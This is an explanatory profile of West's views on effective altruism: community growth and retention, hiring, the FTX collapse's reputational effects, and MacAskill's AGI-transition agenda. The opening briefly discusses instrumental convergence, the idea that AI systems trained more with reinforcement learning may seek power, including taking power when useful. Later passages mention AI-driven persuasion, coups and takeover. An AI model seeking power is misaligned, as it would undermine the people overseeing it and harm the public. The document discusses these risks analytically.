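West has been fairly cautious about instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for AI risk, which is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power. In a 2026 comment, West described the early versions of this argument as claims about systems that maximise a reward, and thought they were worth re-evaluating because developers train much of modern AI differently. West therefore predicted that power-seeking would become more common if reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them, became a larger part of training.

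But West did not find the good behaviour of existing systems very reassuring. Overthrowing the US government would not help an agent add a button to a website, so its not trying to do so is little evidence of what it would do if taking power were useful.

West also worries about the people trying to prevent these dangers. Many of them mean well, but West thought some observers wrongly took this as proof that their work was beneficial, when well-meaning people can still do harm. In another comment, West described often meeting people who overestimate how well AI safety "experts" have things under control.

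OpenAI is an example of how this could happen, though West did not cite it there. In the AMA, West listed OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as companies that arguably combined making money with EA-style goals. A reader guessed that 60 to 80% of EA members would now consider OpenAI's existence a significant net harm. If that view is even roughly right, some of the money and careers meant to make AI safer have done the opposite, and the amount going to "AI safety" would be a poor measure of how much good EA is doing.

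### MacAskill's wider agenda

William MacAskill did quantify EA's priorities in the October 2025 post that mentioned the million-dollar packages. He argued that EA should help make the transition to a society with AGI go well, where AGI means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as an expert. He rejected the views that EA had served its purpose or should return to its original causes. He thought a good transition required much more than AI safety, and his list of neglected problems included the welfare and legal rights of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, AI-enabled coups, and the governance of space.

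MacAskill suggested that about 15% of people in EA should work mainly on causes outside the classic ones, rising to 30% or more over time. He also suggested that these causes might make up at least 30% of what EA teaches newcomers, and that about half of EA's online debate might concern the transition to AGI. He thought that one more person would generally do more good working on these causes than in technical AI safety or safety governance, where fellowships and high pay already attract plenty of people.

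West does not appear to have commented on the post. MacAskill noted that the proposal resembled the "forefront of weirdness", one of three futures West described in 2023. However, AI safety leaves EA in West's version, while MacAskill would keep it and add more causes.

MacAskill's biggest reservation was that the new areas had few organisations able to take people on, much like AI safety around 2014. He also acknowledged that the case is weaker for anyone who thinks AI is very likely to take over, since preventing that might then be all that matters. Nick Laing, a commenter, thought the post paid too much attention to new ideas and too little to people already doing useful work.

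Wei Dai raised a more basic objection, that some of the new problems might be impossible to solve without pausing AI for decades, and that people who built careers on solving them could become overconfident and make a pause harder to agree on. MacAskill favoured slowing AI down but expected diminishing returns. He thought lengthening the transition from six months to a year would be worth at least as much as lengthening it from one decade to two.

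Dai replied that the returns to a longer pause look different when several problems all have to be solved. In Dai's example, if the units are years, people have a 50% chance of solving a problem with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. With four such problems, the chance of solving all of them rises from about 6% to 32% and then 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. In April 2026 Michael Dickens argued that preparing for a pause, for example by agreeing on red lines and tracking AI chips, should rank at least as high as the top causes on MacAskill's list.

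## How does West think the EA community should grow and handle criticism?

In June 2023, West thought EA had too little public discussion of its own strategy, especially from the leaders of its organisations. In *EA Strategy Fortnight (June 12-24)*, West (2023) asked people to publish posts about it during those two weeks. West's own contributions included "Third Wave Effective Altruism".

### Getting people to publish

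West approached leaders of EA organisations, people who had privately shared strategy documents, and people whom others suggested. About half agreed. West called them a convenience sample, skewed towards people who find Forum posts easy to write. West had invited some of them because they and West disagreed.

One commenter felt less inclined to post, expecting to be "completely steamrolled" by higher-status writers. West replied with Forum traffic data showing that when a scandal drew readers to posts about the community, posts on other subjects gained some readers too. He guessed from this that publishing alongside something popular helps slightly. This is weak evidence about famous writers, who might take readers from everyone else without bringing in new ones. A commenter named Jason suggested reserving a few days for lesser-known people. West encouraged Jason to organise this, but Jason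 thought it was too late to ask the other writers to move their posts.

Afterwards, West concluded that a simple event gets people to publish more. Less visible writers had joined hoping for more attention, and prominent ones hoping for less. One reader wrote a long-delayed post on disability after West remarked that participants would probably procrastinate. But when someone later asked about CEA's openness, West called the fortnight nice and said, "I don't have concrete stories of how it made the world better".

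West's ideas for later events included a "Rotblat day", named after a physicist who left the Manhattan Project, when people would post the signs by which they would recognise that their own work was doing harm. Another was a debate on an AI moratorium with recruited authors. West ran a version of this later in 2023 as "Debate series: should we push for a pause on the development of AI?" In October Scott Alexander published an essay on the debate. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought a world that never built AI had an even worse outlook, and favoured short, carefully designed pauses at most.

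West later reduced the method to four steps, which anyone could finish with "a couple days of work":

1. Ask a few people whose feedback authors would value whether they will commit to replying.
2. Tell prospective authors who has agreed, and ask them to write something.
3. Announce the event once five to ten people have agreed.
4. Send several reminders, because people are disorganised.

West said that people often don't post simply because they haven't thought of it. Contests help by supplying a topic and a deadline, while the prize money matters little. West had written that comment only because someone asked. But the advice comes from events West ran while leading CEA, and West acknowledged that the job title and personal connections had probably helped. An unknown user might find it harder to get started.

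### Who joins, and who leaves

In 2021 West published a study of the Twitter accounts that young "intellectual prizewinners", such as Rhodes Scholars and science fair winners, follow. CEA wanted to reach similar people. The researchers found accounts for 553 of 2,711 prizewinners, and 460 of those 553 followed at least one person. About 30% of the 460 followed someone "EA-adjacent". West thought this was a bit higher than expected and suggested working more with popular figures on the edge of EA, such as the journalist Ezra Klein.

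The 30% overstates EA's reach because Bill Gates counted as EA-adjacent and had 74 followers in the sample, more than half of everyone in that group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much closer to EA, had 12. West also tried TikTok with a few others, but decided it was unlikely to be the best use of West's time.

For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) interviewed about 20 people to find out why highly engaged members leave. Keeping people was one of CEA's three main goals at the time. Colleagues and other interviewees had recommended the interviewees as knowledgeable, and most of them organised groups outside universities. Highly engaged members were people who had, for example, built a career around EA, and CEA thought there were 1,500 to 2,500 of them in the world.

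Eleven interviewees said people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit or disagreement, seven a big life event such as moving or having a child, and five burnout or mental health. The most common reason for staying was friends and community, which 12 people mentioned, followed by career benefits with seven.

One commenter pointed out that these were mostly organisers' impressions of why other people had left. David Moss, who worked on the EA Survey, added that 926 highly engaged members had answered the 2019 survey, which asked similar questions. Moss didn't clearly prefer either source. The survey covered a broader group, but its answer options were muddled, while the interviews let people answer in their own words. West thought the main reasons were more or less the same across the sources.

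West then spent a day comparing EA with other movements for the third part of *Retention in EA*:

| Group | Estimated share who drop out within five years |
|---|---|
| The 2,000 or so most engaged EA members | 20% |
| Highly involved teenagers at Southern Baptist megachurches | 54% |
| Vegetarians | 53 to 77% |
| Volunteers for Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights project | 15 to 51% |

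The EA figure is an estimate by Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. West first gave 14 to 26% for vegetarians, having entered annual rates by mistake. A reader noticed that this didn't fit the source, in which people stayed vegetarian for about four to seven years on average. The correction reverses one of West's conclusions, that EA might be slightly worse than vegetarianism at keeping people.

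Another reader thought the churches were doing better than EA, because only 8% of their most committed teenagers had fallen below moderate involvement, and the 54% figure counted anyone who was no longer highly involved. West replied that the researchers had recruited people through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, which would miss many people who had left. The same reader recalled an analysis of the 2018 EA Survey that suggested about 40% of EA members leave within four or five years. That estimate includes less committed members, so it doesn't refute Todd's figure, but it shows that the comparison depends heavily on who counts as a member.

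West later checked Todd's estimate against CEA's records. Of 129 people who worked for EA organisations and had attended a 2020 online conference, about six seemed to have left EA work and stopped using CEA's services by the following year. That is 95.3% retention, almost exactly the annual rate that Todd's estimate implies. However, reading a single Forum post while logged in was enough to count as retained.

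### Jobs and new projects

If people leave because they can't find a way to contribute, it matters how hard EA jobs are to get. *EA Hiring* (West 2022), a series of posts with several co-authors, includes data from 12 CEA vacancies. In the seven main hiring rounds, CEA received an average of 54 applications per round and hired seven people in total, slightly under 2% of applicants.

The post also compared CEA's search for a product manager with hiring at technology companies that used the recruiting software Ashby. CEA hired one in seven of the candidates who reached a late interview, and the companies hired one in five. West and the co-authors thought CEA might be slightly more selective. A commenter thought it was far more selective, because it made only one offer from 52 applicants, while the companies made offers to about one in 12.

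West answered that the number of applicants depends heavily on advertising. A later product manager vacancy drew 113 applicants after it appeared on job boards outside EA, though CEA's standards had not really changed. West did delete a sentence in the summary calling an applicant's chances "similar to industry averages". The commenter made the stronger argument about those chances, but West's point explains why they are a poor measure of CEA's standards.

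West also wanted to stop good applicants from ruling themselves out as overqualified. In *You should join an EA organization with too many employees*, West and colleagues (2022) cited an estimate that companies capture about 2% of the value their innovations create. Companies therefore spend less on improving their products than would be best for society, and an altruistic organisation should spend more. This supports larger teams only if the extra staff wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

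In *Thoughts on being overqualified for EA positions*, West added that startups often do well early on because brilliant founders do everything, including sales and fixing bugs. These startups run into trouble when people with merely the right qualifications take over.

West was much less keen on startups as a place to learn. West called the advice to take a job instead "basically the only opinion" that regularly changed EA members' minds within a few minutes. An established company offers better-matched tasks and mentors, as well as repeated practice. It might spend a month every year reviewing its sales, with staff commenting on each other's reviews, while employees at a startup switch quickly between tasks. West acknowledged that programmes like Y Combinator partly make up for a founder's lack of guidance.

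Commenters raised several exceptions to this advice. One said that people undervalued by employers may get more interesting work by founding something, and may work harder because they care about it more. Another thought that startups offer more breadth and that motivated people can find mentors elsewhere. Yonatan Cale replied that founding a startup is a great way to learn how to found a startup. West had already acknowledged that some companies are bad for professional development and some startups are excellent. The advice is therefore a default, and it suits people who want a particular skill better than people who want to become founders.

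### Did FTX damage EA's reputation?

In *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, West (2023) and a co-author who posts as 2ndRichter compiled existing surveys. They concluded that, overall, the collapse had not changed attitudes to EA very much.

The evidence for this came mostly from people who barely knew EA. In a survey on American campuses, 13 of the 233 students who had encountered EA (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. West first reported 18 students, then corrected the number after a reader questioned how small the share was. In surveys of the American public by the research group Rethink Priorities, about 99% of people who knew of EA did not mention FTX. Attitudes among those who knew of EA remained positive and may have improved.

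Inside EA the effect was much larger. Rethink Priorities found in December 2022 that members' satisfaction had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. More than 30% had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures. Jamie Elsey calculated from 951 members' answers that satisfaction had fallen for 43% and risen for only 4%. Sarah Levin pointed out that a drop of up to a point is large on such a scale, because averages rarely fall below 7 when unhappy people leave and don't answer surveys.

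Michael Plant blamed the loss of trust on leaders who had gone quiet after the collapse and had changed little since. West agreed that some had been slow to communicate, and said this was part of the reason for the fortnight.

Jason objected that the surveys should have asked directly about people's concerns, since someone who thought less of EA because of FTX might not mention it when asked what EA means. Another commenter wanted data on groups close to EA, such as machine-learning researchers, and West agreed this would be useful. West had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed, but guessed that EA members in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about "EA drama".

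In October 2023 an anonymous Forum user published further data and described a clear and sizeable deterioration across many measures of EA. West responded that CEA's internal estimates showed more growth, and he expected members' opinions to partly recover. A later Rethink Priorities survey, reported in *Updates on community health survey results*, found that 39% of respondents had become less engaged over the previous year and 29% more engaged. About 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. These figures describe behaviour, so they don't directly test West's forecast about opinions, but they don't look like a full recovery.

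The argument resumed on 29 November 2023, during the crisis over OpenAI's board. West wrote that most news stories have almost no lasting effect and cited the FTX post as an example. Oliver Habryka called the post's evidence "shoddy" and argued that "Reputation is lazily-evaluated". In programming, a lazily evaluated value is computed only when something needs it. In his view, most people have no opinion of EA until its decisions affect them, at which point they look it up and read about FTX.

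When West asked for evidence, Habryka searched for "Effective Altruism OpenAI" and listed the top five results, from Bloomberg, Reddit, the *Wall Street Journal*, *Wired* and Semafor, all of which mentioned FTX. West replied that the post was about whether such mentions had changed people's feelings, not how often journalists made them.

They then tried Twitter. West found no reference to FTX until the 36th post, while Habryka, sorting by date, found three in the first ten. A few days later West sorted by date too and found none in 40. West concluded that the results mostly reflected whatever people were discussing that day, and that a useful answer would need data collected over time.

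Habryka was probably right about the people who matter most to EA's plans, and some of the best evidence is in West's own post. Among Americans who knew of EA, those who also knew of FTX viewed EA about one and a half standard deviations less favourably, a very large gap. The estimate was highly uncertain, and these people may have already disliked EA. Still, the gap is what we would expect if Habryka were right, and a survey of people who have never looked into EA can't rule that out. West also acknowledged in a footnote that groups such as OpenAI's staff might have changed their minds even if the average person had not.

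### Criticism as a sign of influence

By 2026 West saw bad press as partly a sign of success. West thought the amount of negative coverage over time had matched EA's influence and general newsworthiness quite well. West had noticed that a story gets more than ten times the attention if the journalist can put "Elon Musk" in the title. When someone suggested that people simply hate philosophers, West answered that this didn't explain why they focused on EA.

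West still wanted EA to point to its achievements, but thought it should expect people to support its policies while hating the "extremists" who campaign for them. His example was Martin Luther King, who was extremely unpopular while Congress was passing civil rights laws. Even Lyndon Johnson, who was too unpopular to run again, had a net approval rating that stayed more than 13 points above King's lowest.

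The comparison shows that a movement can win while the public dislikes its best-known leader, but not that dislike is a sign of winning, because many unpopular movements fail and West chose one that succeeded. King's critics were also largely reacting to his demands, whereas much of EA's worst coverage was about a donor's fraud, which did nothing to advance EA's policies. West's claim is more plausible for coverage of AI regulation, where opponents have a reason to attack EA only if they think it might succeed.

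West was more concerned about how criticism affects people inside EA. In a quick take, West worried that people who do EA work get too much criticism relative to praise, and proposed awards that Forum members would vote on. One reader replied that awards would encourage only a tiny group, and another worried that they could become a popularity contest.

As a moderator, West also had to separate critics from people trying to distort the discussion. In January 2023, many new accounts joined the Forum to vote on threads about "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited racial differences. Habryka wanted to cancel votes from recent accounts. West was willing to remove obvious offenders but hesitated to go further because some newcomers might be sincere. West preferred a rule counting votes from any account that was at least a week old or had earned a little karma, the Forum's points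 for well-received posts.

### Should something replace EA?

Some critics think EA is no longer worth defending. West replied to one of them in a comment posted in or before April 2024. The critic doubted that small changes could turn EA into something people would be excited to grow, and wanted people to talk directly about the issues they cared about and build a field around each one. The critic thought this would give them a relatively clean slate and a better chance to stop bad actors.

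The proposal is attractive partly because someone who campaigns against factory farming or for AI regulation under another name doesn't have to answer for Bankman-Fried. The members who promote EA's ideas without using its name already follow part of the proposal. AI safety might separate from EA anyway, as West suggested in 2023.

West replied that imagined alternatives mostly seem better "because they are imaginary", while realistic ones have plenty of flaws too. West remembered the animal rights movement before EA. At the first national conference West attended, PETA co-founder Ingrid Newkirk gave a keynote arguing against choosing tactics on the basis that they help more animals. West's understanding was also that EA deserved much of the credit for removing bad actors from animal advocacy, for example through funders requiring groups to follow certain employment practices.

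This is a good reason to doubt that a movement built around one cause will be better run, but a weaker reason to keep EA together now, since funders could impose the same conditions without sharing a movement with people who work on AI. In West's retention interviews, which took place before FTX failed, only one of the 20 or so interviewees mentioned disagreement about causes as a reason for leaving.

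*Update on cause area focus working group* reported that respondents strongly opposed making the term "effective altruism" taboo, rating their agreement between 0 and 3 on a ten-point scale. Three of them nevertheless favored a middle course, in which CEA would run only conferences about particular causes or questions.

West conceded that a flawed alternative might still be better than EA. To find out, people would have to compare EA with actual alternatives, and West valued the work of those who had begun to do so.
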